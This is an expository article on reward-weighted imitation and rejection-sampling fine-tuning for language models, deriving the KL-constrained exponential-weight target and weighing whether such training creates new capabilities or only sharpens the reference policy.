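# Whether reward-weighted imitation produces new capabilities or only sharpens the reference policy

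## What reward-weighted imitation is and what counts as a new capability

Reward-weighted imitation is a way of training a model on its own attempts at a task, with more weight on the attempts that earned more reward. For example, a language model might write 100 answers to one mathematics problem. A checker compares each answer with the known solution and finds that ten are right. The model then trains on only those ten, raising the probability it gives to each word in them. Afterwards, it might get the problem right eighty times in a hundred instead of ten.

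Researchers agree that such gains happen but disagree about what kind of gain they are. On one reading, training has only made an existing ability more reliable, since the model produced all ten answers before any training. Researchers call this sharpening. On the other reading, a model trained on thousands of successes across many problems and several rounds ends up solving problems that it could not have solved before in any reasonable number of attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes an active debate with experiments on both sides. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the question has no general answer because the answer depends on what the model could do beforehand.

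### Terms and the pass@k measure

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in a state, $\pi(a|s)$. For a robot, the state might be the angles of its joints and the action a motor command. For a language model, the state is a prompt $x$ and the action a whole response $y$. The reference policy, $\mu$, is the policy that produced the samples, and training keeps the new policy close to it. With language models it is usually the base model, which is the network after pretraining on text. The reward is a number that scores an action, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same state. In the example the average reward is 0.1, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.9 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.1.

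The support of a policy is the set of behaviours to which it gives a probability above zero. To measure how far a new policy has moved from the reference, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is the average log ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference, taken over the new policy's outputs. If the model in the example started giving only right answers, in the same proportions as before, each would be ten times as likely and the divergence would be log 10, about 2.3. The divergence is infinite if the new policy ever produces an output that the reference never does.

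A plain accuracy score hides the difference between a problem that a model never solves and one that it solves once in 200 tries. Hence pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator. Draw n attempts per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and average over problems:

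$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio is the share of all k-sized subsets of the n attempts that contain no correct attempt. The formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the success rate c/n, is simpler, but Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased, giving estimates that are too low on average. With ten correct answers in 100 attempts and k = 10, the estimator gives 0.67 and the simpler formula gives 0.65.

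One of the programming problems in their test had a success rate of 0.005 per attempt. A single attempt (k = 1) at such a problem will almost always fail, but 100 attempts will include at least one success about 39% of the time. Their model Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code, solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. They also found that more random sampling works better when k is large, so an evaluator who samples a base model with too little randomness will underrate it. Researchers disagree about what a high pass@k proves about a model's ability.

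### A short history

Reward-weighted imitation predates language models. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a learning rule that can make large jumps in a model's parameters, whereas other methods follow a gradient. They gave conditions under which the rule is guaranteed to raise the average reward, and proved this by mapping the rule onto expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting data and refitting a model to it.

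In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) applied reward-weighted imitation to robot arms. The arm executes noisy motor commands, an exponential function turns each command's reward into a positive weight, and a weighted regression fits the next controller. After about two hours of training in simulation, an arm with three degrees of freedom traced a figure of eight with commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replaced the raw reward with the advantage and reused samples from earlier policies. Their weights, exp(advantage/β), follow from a limit on the KL divergence, and the temperature β sets how strongly reward affects the weights.

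With language models, the weights are usually just 0 and 1, and the method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested a setup close to the opening example. Models already trained on human-written solutions generated 100 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions, one for each distinct chain of equations. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 53.3 correct solutions per question, of which only 5.25 were distinct. Training on the distinct solutions raised its accuracy on new questions from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged 88.7 correct solutions but only 2.78 distinct ones, and its accuracy did not improve. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the lack of variety,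 which suggests that the variety of correct solutions a reference policy produces matters more than how often it is correct.

Expert iteration repeats the cycle of sampling, selecting and imitating, each time sampling from the latest policy. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced it for the board game Hex. A slow tree search finds good moves, a neural network learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides the next search. Most language-model versions drop the search and sample from the model again. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) showed that nearly the whole family fits the expectation-maximization scheme. In its version, the latest model generates the samples, but each round of fine-tuning restarts from the base model to limit drift. Returns diminished after a couple of rounds. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko,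 Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls expert iteration standard for training language-model agents, and the training of *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents in the physical world, included a round of it between two stages of reinforcement learning.

### How it differs from policy-gradient reinforcement learning

Many of the experiments on new capabilities use policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh samples, raising the probability of those with above-average reward and lowering that of the rest. It matches reward-weighted imitation for a single step on fresh samples if rewards are 0 or 1 and the average reward is not subtracted, because both methods then only raise the probability of successful samples. After that step, a policy-gradient method keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, whereas reward-weighted imitation, as Singh and colleagues point out,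 fits a fixed batch from the previous round.

They also treat failures differently. GRPO, the policy-gradient method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores each answer by its reward minus the mean for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. In the opening example, a right answer scores +3 and a wrong one −1/3, so the ninety failures also affect the update. If all 100 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so GRPO, like imitation, gets no training signal from them.

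*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with policy gradients on mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over three benchmarks, the base model scored 23.6%, repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning 52.3%, the same method with a correction for stale samples 56.1%, and GRPO, a policy-gradient method, 56.3%. Imitation learned faster at first, but its entropy (the spread of its probability over possible outputs) dropped quickly and GRPO overtook it. Findings about average scores therefore seem to carry over fairly well from one method to the other, at least on problems like these, but findings about variety carry over less well. A new capability produced by policy gradients is only weak evidence that imitation would produce one, since plain imitation never trains against failed outputs and loses variety sooner.

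### Three meanings of "new"

People who disagree about new capabilities often mean different things by "new". On the strictest meaning, a behaviour is new if it lies outside the reference policy's support. Exact reward-weighted imitation can never produce such a behaviour. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, worked out the exact update for positive rewards:

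$$\pi_{n+1}(a|s)=\pi_n(a|s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Here Q is the expected return of the action and V is the average return in that state. An action that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability. This hardly constrains language models, because their last layer gives every string of words some positive probability, so the support already includes every proof of any theorem, correct or incorrect. A neural network also shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one problem shifts the probabilities on others. The exact update doesn't do this because it works on each state separately.

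It is more useful to call behaviour new when it is within the reference policy's support but too rare to find with a practical number of samples. A model then has a new capability if it succeeds on tasks that the reference policy does not solve within a generous number of attempts. Any claim of a new capability has to include that number, because an answer with probability one in 1,000 will probably be missing from 100 samples but will almost certainly appear in 10,000.

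Whether a gain counts as a new capability can depend heavily on how many attempts the original model is allowed. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model produced a certain target string about 0.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward failed to improve this rate, while a reward for partial resemblance to the string raised it to nearly 50%. This is good evidence that the form of the reward matters. But 200 samples from the original model would contain the string about 63% of the time, so the gain is sharpening if the budget is a few hundred attempts. The paper nonetheless presents the result as a challenge to the view that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model can already do.

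"New" can also mean success on kinds of task that the model never trained on. After training on mathematics or code, Singh and colleagues' models improved on related tests outside the training set, including a Hungarian school-leaving examination in mathematics. This generalisation is compatible with sharpening, since the base model might have passed the same tests given a few more tries. It is also hard to be sure that a task is unfamiliar. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* points out that when a trained model does something surprising, researchers usually cannot tell whether the behaviour was absent before, rare, or present in the pretraining data.

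### Four regimes from elicitation to creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, build on the budget-based meaning. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it only reweights behaviours within this support, and creation if it changes the support itself. They call this a free-energy perspective because the trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference policy has the same form as the trade-off between energy and entropy in physics. They describe four regimes, ranging from elicitation to creation.

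In demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and training makes it more consistent. Much instruction-following and formatting is of this kind. Tail reweighting concerns behaviour that seldom appears in a single attempt but does appear among many. The ten right answers in 100 are an easy case. Gains from tail reweighting can be abrupt, because a rare, well-rewarded answer overtakes a common one once the gap in reward, divided by β, exceeds the log of the ratio of the common answer's old probability to the rare one's. Li and Liu warn that such a jump is easy to mistake for the creation of a new capability.

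In barrier-crossing discovery, the finished behaviour depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling fails to complete, as in long reasoning or multi-step tool use. Producing the behaviour takes search, rewards for useful steps, tools, or an environment to interact with. In the unsupported regime, the model gives the behaviour zero probability, so sampling never produces an example to reward or imitate, and only new information or a better base model will help.

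In reply to the objection that reinforcement learning creates capabilities, Li and Liu agree that it can contribute but deny that the reward does so alone. Checking an answer is often easier than writing a perfect one, so a system with a checker may find strategies that no human demonstrated. Li and Liu credit the search, interaction or new information that makes unlikely trajectories available to be rewarded. They defend supervised training on the same grounds, since its examples can come from a search or a checker as well as from people. A fair comparison for reinforcement learning is therefore fine-tuning on reward-selected samples, which is reward-weighted imitation.

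This reply works better for one round of training than for many. Suppose a solution needs two independent steps, each of which the base model gets right once in 1,000 attempts, so that it gets the whole solution right once in a million. If easier problems reward each step separately, reweighting alone, without search or tools, might raise the success rate to one in two for each step and one in four for the whole solution. Each round would count as elicitation, yet together they would have changed what the model can reach. Qu's scheme covers this case because it separates whether complete solutions turn up at a feasible budget from whether the model can carry out each component skill by itself. Qu calls a model composition-limited if it has the skills but the solutions don't turn up, and acquisition-limited if it lacks the skills too. Whether real models carry skills from easy problems to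 hard ones in this way is an experimental question that Li and Liu's framework cannot settle, and they concede that accessible support has no unique estimator.

### Why the answer matters for safety

If training only sharpens a model, safety evaluators can sample the base model heavily and treat any behaviour that never appears as out of reach for later training of the same kind. That test is falsely reassuring if training creates new capabilities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes beyond sampling by briefly training a model's checkpoints, once with true rewards and once with random ones, to see how each responds. A similar doubt applies to safety training, which might remove a harmful behaviour or only make it rarer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) argues that it lowers the probability of harmful outputs and leaves the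 underlying ability in place. The paper's theoretical case extrapolates a long way from results on reasoning, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports a similar argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" over existing capabilities. Making a behaviour rare gives little protection against repeated attempts, since one with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts. The review also describes filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data instead. Models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered data still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on text about biological threats. That attack supplied outside text, so it was a harder test than training a model on its own samples.

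## How a limit on KL divergence leads to exponential weights

The weights exp(A/β), where A is the advantage and β the temperature, come from solving for the policy that earns the most reward among those that stay close to the policy that generated the data. This solution is the main theoretical reason for thinking that reward-weighted imitation only sharpens that policy. Peng and colleagues give the full derivation, which contains several approximations. Some of them affect whether training can produce anything new.

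Suppose a language model answers a mathematics problem wrongly with probability 0.90, solves it by a common correct method with probability 0.09, and solves it by a rare correct method with probability 0.01. A third correct method has probability zero under the model. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

### Measuring improvement over the old policy

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, with later rewards discounted. The aim is to make J(π) exceed J(μ), the expected reward of the sampling policy, by as much as possible. A lemma that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 expresses this improvement through advantages:

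$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^\mu(s,a)\right]$$

Here $d_\pi$ describes how often the new policy visits each state, and $A^\mu(s,a)$ is the return from taking action a and then following the old policy, minus the old policy's average return from that state. The lemma holds because each advantage equals the immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Summing the advantages along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the starting state. The average of this difference over the new policy's trajectories is J(π) − J(μ).

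Nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it runs, so Peng and colleagues use the old policy's states, $d_\mu$, in place of $d_\pi$. This substitution is accurate to first order for small policy changes, but its error can grow as the policies move apart, which is why they limit the KL divergence. For example, a robot that learns a different first step may end up in positions that the old data hardly cover. For a language model, the error depends on what counts as an action. If the action is a whole response, the substitution introduces no error, because the prompts come from a dataset whichever policy is used. If each word is an action, the state includes the text so far, which does depend on the policy. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the method to language models, treats each word as an action.

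The advantage is also limited because it measures what an action achieves when the old policy chooses the actions that follow. A good first step will have a low advantage if the old policy usually gets the second step wrong. Its advantage can rise in a later round, once the policy has improved at the second step.

### Solving for the target distribution

Ideally the divergence KL(π‖μ) would stay below some limit ε in every state, but enforcing this is intractable, so Peng and colleagues limit the average over states. This is a weaker limit, because it allows the policy to change a lot in a few states if it barely changes in the others. They then replace the limit with a penalty of β per unit of divergence.

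With the penalty in place, each state becomes a separate problem. The quantity to maximise, known as the Lagrangian, is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)A(a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\;+\;\lambda\Big(1-\sum_a\pi(a)\Big)$$

The last term, with multiplier λ, forces the probabilities to sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

$$A(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-\beta-\lambda=0$$

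and therefore log π(a) = log μ(a) + A(a)/β − 1 − λ/β. The final two terms are the same for every action, so they only rescale the result. Exponentiating both sides gives the target distribution:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A^\mu(s,a)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\mu(a|s)\exp\!\left(\frac{A^\mu(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential appears because the KL penalty contains a logarithm. The penalised objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), so the target policy π* maximises it, and any other policy π falls short by β times its KL divergence from π*.

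The usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which He and colleagues start from, is reward minus a KL penalty towards a reference model. Its solution has the same form as the target of reward-weighted imitation. A policy-gradient method with the same penalty would reach the same distribution as exact reward-weighted imitation if it could optimise perfectly. In practice, the two methods differ in how they approach that distribution from finite samples. A policy-gradient method without the penalty does not have this target, so the results below apply to it only in part.

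### The four answers after training

In the example, the average reward is 0.1, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.9 and wrong ones −0.1. Subtracting the average scales every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the policy is normalized, so the rewards can be used directly. With β = 0.5, a correct answer gets the weight e² ≈ 7.39 and a wrong one gets 1. Multiplying the four old probabilities by these weights gives 0.90, 0.665, 0.074 and 0, and dividing by their sum, 1.639, gives the new policy. A second round repeats the calculation with the new policy as the reference.

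| | Wrong | Common method | Rare method | Unknown method | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.41 |
| After two rounds | 0.142 | 0.773 | 0.086 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 2.30 |

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.10 to 0.45 and then to 0.86. The common method stays nine times as likely as the rare one, and the unknown method's probability stays at zero.

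The divergences don't add up across rounds. The second round moves the policy by only 0.36 nats from where the first one left it, yet the total distance from the original is 1.58. A limit on each round is therefore a weak limit on the whole run. He and colleagues deal with this by penalising divergence both from the current sampling policy $\pi_t$, with strength β, and from a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength α. Their target is

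$$\pi^*\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}\;\pi_t^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

If α = 0.5 in the example, the probability of a correct answer converges to 0.45 over repeated exact rounds of this kind, whereas it approaches 1 with a moving reference alone. An answer with zero probability under either policy stays at zero here too.

### From the target to a training loss

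The target is a list of probabilities, and a neural network has to be fitted to it. Peng and colleagues choose the network that minimises KL(π*‖π), averaged over states. Only one part of that divergence depends on the network: the average of log π under the target. Since the target is μ multiplied by the weights, an average over the old policy's samples can stand in for it:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu,\;a\sim\mu}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A^\mu(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

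This is ordinary supervised training with a weight on each sample. It requires no samples from the new policy, so it works on stored data. However, an action missing from the data contributes nothing, no matter how good it would have been, and rare methods can disappear as a result.

The loss omits the factor 1/Z(s) that appears in the target. This is harmless if every state has its own adjustable probabilities. But when a network shares parameters across states, fitting one state can worsen the fit at another, and without the factor, states with a large Z(s) have more influence. This is one reason to subtract a baseline. If the model solves a second, easier problem 90% of the time, then with raw rewards and β = 0.5, Z is 6.75 for the easy problem and 1.64 for the hard one. The easy problem, which the model already solves well, therefore gets about four times as much weight. Subtracting each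 problem's average reward changes the figures to 1.12 and 1.34. Peng and colleagues found that removing the baseline clearly hurt performance in simulated control, though they didn't trace the effect to this factor. For the baseline, He and colleagues use the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt, which avoids training a second network to predict values.

In the strictly constrained problem, β is the value that makes the divergence equal ε, so it must be recomputed every round, as earlier methods did. Peng and colleagues instead fixed β at 0.05 in all their experiments because this was simpler and worked. With β fixed, the size of the step varies between rounds. In the example, three rounds at β = 0.5 move the policy by 0.41, 0.36 and 0.09 nats. The step also varies between problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, one round at β = 0.5 would raise that to only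 7%.

Small temperatures also cause a numerical problem. At β = 0.05, an advantage of 0.9 produces a weight of about 66 million, so a single such sample would dominate the batch. Peng and colleagues therefore cap the weights at 20. This keeps training stable, but at β = 0.05 it gives every advantage above 0.15 the same weight.

Noise in the rewards causes a subtler problem. The derivation uses the average return of each action, but the data usually contain a single observed return. Exponentiating single returns favours actions that occasionally get high returns, because the average of an exponential exceeds the exponential of the average. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. If the weight is 3 to the power of the reward, the average weight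 is 3 for the first action and 11/3 for the second, so training would favour the worse action. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, finds the same risk-seeking tendency in a related formulation, where the exponentiated reward represents the probability that a step was optimal. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this kind when they estimate returns from a mixture of past policies, but report that the method still works.

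The problem is milder for math problems with checked answers. A fixed checker always gives the same response the same reward, so luck cannot affect a response's weight. Even if the checker is noisy, 0/1 rewards cannot reverse the ranking of two responses, because the average weight still rises with the chance of passing. Graded, noisy rewards such as game scores can reverse it.

### Filtering as the limit of low temperature

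With 0/1 rewards, a correct answer outweighs a wrong one by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. That is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and it grows without limit as β approaches zero. The wrong answers then vanish from the target. If p is the reference policy's chance of success, what remains is

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\to\;\begin{cases}\mu(y|x)/p & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

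This is the reference policy conditioned on success, which is also the distribution of samples that pass the check. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is therefore reward-weighted imitation at the lowest possible temperature. In the example, its target policy uses the common method with probability 0.9 and the rare one with probability 0.1.

The divergence of this target from the reference is log(1/p), so filtering has no parameter to control how far the policy should move. The target is 0.1 nats from the reference for a problem that the model solves nine times in ten, and 6.9 nats for one that it solves once in a thousand. The hardest problems therefore pull the policy furthest, even though they supply the fewest examples. Any limit on this movement has to come from another part of the training procedure, such as restarting each round from the base model, as Singh and colleagues did.

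If the model never solves the problem, exponential weights leave the target identical to the reference, and a filter returns an empty dataset.

### What the zero that stays zero proves

Dividing the target probability of one action by that of another removes Z and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(b)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{A(a)-A(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

An exact update preserves the relative odds of two actions with equal reward. An action with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero for any finite reward, even after repeated exact updates. The KL penalty alone guarantees this, because any policy that gives such an action positive probability has infinite divergence from the reference and therefore an infinitely bad score.

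That is a theorem about the target distribution, but trained language models hardly ever assign a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the unknown method has a probability of 10⁻¹² and earns the same reward as the other correct methods. Two exact rounds would multiply its probability by about 8.6, which would still leave it too rare to appear in any realistic number of samples. The practical barrier is therefore the limited number of samples, which can be overcome in ways that a true zero cannot.

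A model could gain a new capability through transfer between prompts, since all prompts share the network's parameters. If a method the model doesn't know to use on one problem is common on another, training on the second problem may also raise the method's probability on the first. The derivation neither predicts this transfer nor rules it out, because it happens in the fitting step, where the network departs from the target. Evidence that a model learned to solve a previously unsolved problem this way would therefore not contradict the theorem.

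Repeated sampling also changes what the model is likely to find. Suppose that one in every hundred solutions by the rare method contains a useful shortcut. At the start, the shortcut appears once in 10,000 attempts, so a batch of 1,000 samples has about a 10% chance of including it. After two rounds, it appears once in about 1,170 attempts, and the same size batch has a 58% chance. If shorter solutions earn more reward, the next round can then increase the shortcut's probability further. Each exact step preserves the support and only reweights existing behaviour, but this reweighting makes the shortcut likely enough to appear in a batch that the model can train on it.

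The theorem doesn't settle whether reward-weighted imitation produces new capabilities in the budget-based sense of "new". That depends on how many samples each round draws, how the network generalises and how many rounds follow.

### Imitation as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, reach weighted imitation by another route, building on older work in robot learning. Their starting point is the expected reward itself, with no KL limit. They rewrite it as an average over samples from the reference policy, correcting for the change in probabilities:

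$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to the ratio π(y)/μ(y), with rewards that are never negative, gives

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(y)\log\pi(y)\right]+\text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on the new policy. With 0/1 rewards, the remaining term is the success rate times the average log-probability of the successful samples, which is the objective of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Training on filtered samples therefore raises a lower bound on the true expected reward, which helps explain why such a simple method works.

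The floor equals the true success rate only before training, when every ratio is 1 and both are 0.10 in the example. After one round, the ratio for correct answers is about 4.5, so the true rate is 0.45 and the floor is 0.25. After two rounds, they are 0.86 and 0.32. At the limit of filtering, the true rate is 1 and the floor is 0.33. The gap widens because the logarithm grows much more slowly than the ratio it replaces. A rise in the floor therefore becomes weaker evidence about the true reward as the policy moves away from its starting point.

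The slack is harmless in the example because the policy ends up always correct. Qin and Springenberg give a case where imitation doesn't reach the best policy. A player chooses between two levers, where the left pays 1 half of the time and the right always pays 1. The reference policy picks each equally often. Among the successes, right outnumbers left by two to one, so a policy trained on them still pulls left a third of the time and earns 5/6 on average. Filtering discards the failures, which were the evidence against the left lever. Fresh rounds of sampling and filtering would gradually raise the share of right pulls from 2/3 to 4/5, then 8/9, and so on.

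The paper's own remedy needs no fresh samples. It weights each successful sample by q/μ, where q is a slightly older copy of the policy in training. For a fixed q, the best fit is proportional to q times the reward, so each update of q acts like another round on the same data. In the lever example, these updates recover the optimal policy. The ratios can become very large when responses are long, so they have to be clipped or smoothed.

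The remedy also helped when Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated reasoning examples. The model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 56.7% for plain fine-tuning on a version of the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. The result supports the weighting but has little bearing on new capabilities, because the reasoning examples came from a stronger Gemini model. The researchers couldn't access that model's probabilities, so they used the starting model as a stand-in for the reference.

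A tighter bound does not always produce a better model. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each demonstration by its probability under the current model. They proved that its bound is tighter than that of plain fine-tuning whenever those probabilities differ. But examples that are already likely under the model gain weight, become likelier still, and crowd out the rest. After training on 10,000 medical questions, a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 33.4% with plain fine-tuning and 29.2% with the dynamic weighting, below the 31.4% it scored before any training. Adding a small KL penalty towards the base model to the dynamic weighting raised the score to 42.0%. On mathematics, with a Qwen model, the dynamic weighting worked well without the penalty, so the need for it seems to depend on the domain.

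Both papers assume that the new policy stays within the support of the reference. If rewards are non-negative, the inequality holds even without this assumption, because any reward earned outside the support only adds to the true value. But the bound doesn't include that reward, so training on the reference's samples doesn't steer the policy toward it.

### Convergence over repeated rounds

Sharpening might seem hard to square with the title of the paper by Štrupl and colleagues, which announces that reward-weighted regression converges to a global optimum. They first show that no round of their update, which multiplies each action's probability by Q/V (its expected return over the state's average), can make the policy worse. If the new policy chooses just the next action and the old one takes over afterwards, the expected return rises by

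$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_n}\left[Q(s,a)\right]}{V(s)}$$

The gain is zero only when all the actions the policy takes have equal returns. Repeated rounds provably drive the policy towards optimal actions in every state. The shortfall shrinks at least geometrically when there are finitely many states and actions, but it can shrink more slowly when they are continuous.

The theorem guarantees the best policy only under strong assumptions. The returns Q and V must be known exactly, and the policy must be able to represent any set of probabilities, which rules out neural networks. All rewards must be positive. Most importantly for new capabilities, the starting policy must give every action a positive probability, so the theorem is consistent with support preservation. Štrupl and colleagues illustrated the theorem in a small grid of four rooms, where they could compute the returns almost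 exactly, and the policies converged smoothly in 100 runs from random starting points.

Rewards must be positive, and the way they are made positive affects how fast the policy improves. The four-answer example doesn't meet this requirement, because wrong answers earn 0. If we add 1 to every reward, the requirement is met and the odds of a correct answer double each round, so its probability passes 99% after ten rounds. If we add 10 instead, the odds grow by a factor of only 1.1 each round, and passing 99% takes 72 rounds. Štrupl and colleagues allow rewards to be shifted and rescaled in this way, but they exclude exponential weights because exponentiating random rewards can change which action is best, as the gamble described above shows. Their proof therefore doesn't directly cover the method of Peng and colleagues.

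The largest gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem assumes exact returns, while practical training relies on samples. If the unknown method again had a probability of 10⁻¹² but earned a reward of 2 where the common method earned 1, its odds against the common method would double in every exact round, and it would overtake it after 37 rounds. A sampled training run would need about a trillion attempts before the method was likely to appear even once. Until then, the run would converge on the common and rare methods.

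In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) later extended the theory to related methods that do reinforcement learning by supervised training. These methods train a policy to reach whatever goals its past attempts happened to reach. The paper proves that they give near-optimal behaviour when the environment is close enough to deterministic and some further conditions hold. It also gives examples in which a tiny change to a noisy environment changes performance abruptly. Writing text is deterministic in the paper's sense, because adding a word to a response always produces the same longer text, but these proofs also don't cover neural networks or limited samples.

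## Whether the result is mode-covering, with a test on Lean proofs

The exact target distribution of reward-weighted imitation keeps the reference policy's relative odds among equally rewarded answers, so in theory a rare correct method survives training. In practice, models often lose such methods. They may then solve fewer problems than the reference policy when both get many attempts at each problem, and later rounds of training cannot build on a method that no longer appears in the samples.

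Weighted imitation is mode-covering in the sense that, when a model cannot match its target exactly, the fit spreads over all the target's peaks, or modes, rather than settling on a few. Only the fitting step has this property. Variety can still disappear because the target is narrow or because rare answers never reach the training data, and repeated rounds make both problems worse.

### Two KL divergences with different jobs

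KL divergence changes when its two arguments swap places, and reward-weighted imitation uses it in both directions. The constraint, KL(π‖μ), limits how far the policy may move from the reference, and so it shapes the target π*. The projection, KL(π*‖π_θ), measures how badly a network π_θ fits that target. For a given target, researchers call the two possible ways of measuring the fit the forward and the reverse KL:

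$$\text{forward: }\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\qquad\quad \text{reverse: }\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it grows without limit as the network's probability for something the target produces approaches zero, but it rises only mildly if the network also produces other things. The reverse KL averages over the network's outputs, so it becomes very large if the network produces something the target excludes, but it increases only a little if the network leaves out a whole peak of the target.

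Suppose a vehicle can avoid an obstacle by steering 30° left or 30° right. The target distribution has two equal peaks at those angles, each with a standard deviation of 5°, and the policy is a single Gaussian. Minimising the forward KL matches the target's mean and variance, which gives a Gaussian centred on 0° with a standard deviation of 30.4°. Its most likely action is to drive straight into the obstacle, and about 49% of its actions lie between 20° left and 20° right. Only 32% fall within 10° of either peak, compared with 95% of the target's. Minimising the reverse KL produces a Gaussian centred on one of the two peaks.

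| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0°, standard deviation 30.4° | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Centre 30°, standard deviation 5° | 35.3 | 0.7 |

The 0.7 in the last cell is log 2, the penalty for dropping a peak that holds half of the target's probability. The penalty for dropping a method that holds a tenth of it would be only 0.11 nats, so a reverse fit can drop rare methods with little penalty. A forward fit avoids dropping them but can put probability on bad actions that lie between good ones. This is a practical concern for weighted imitation in continuous control, where policies are often Gaussian.

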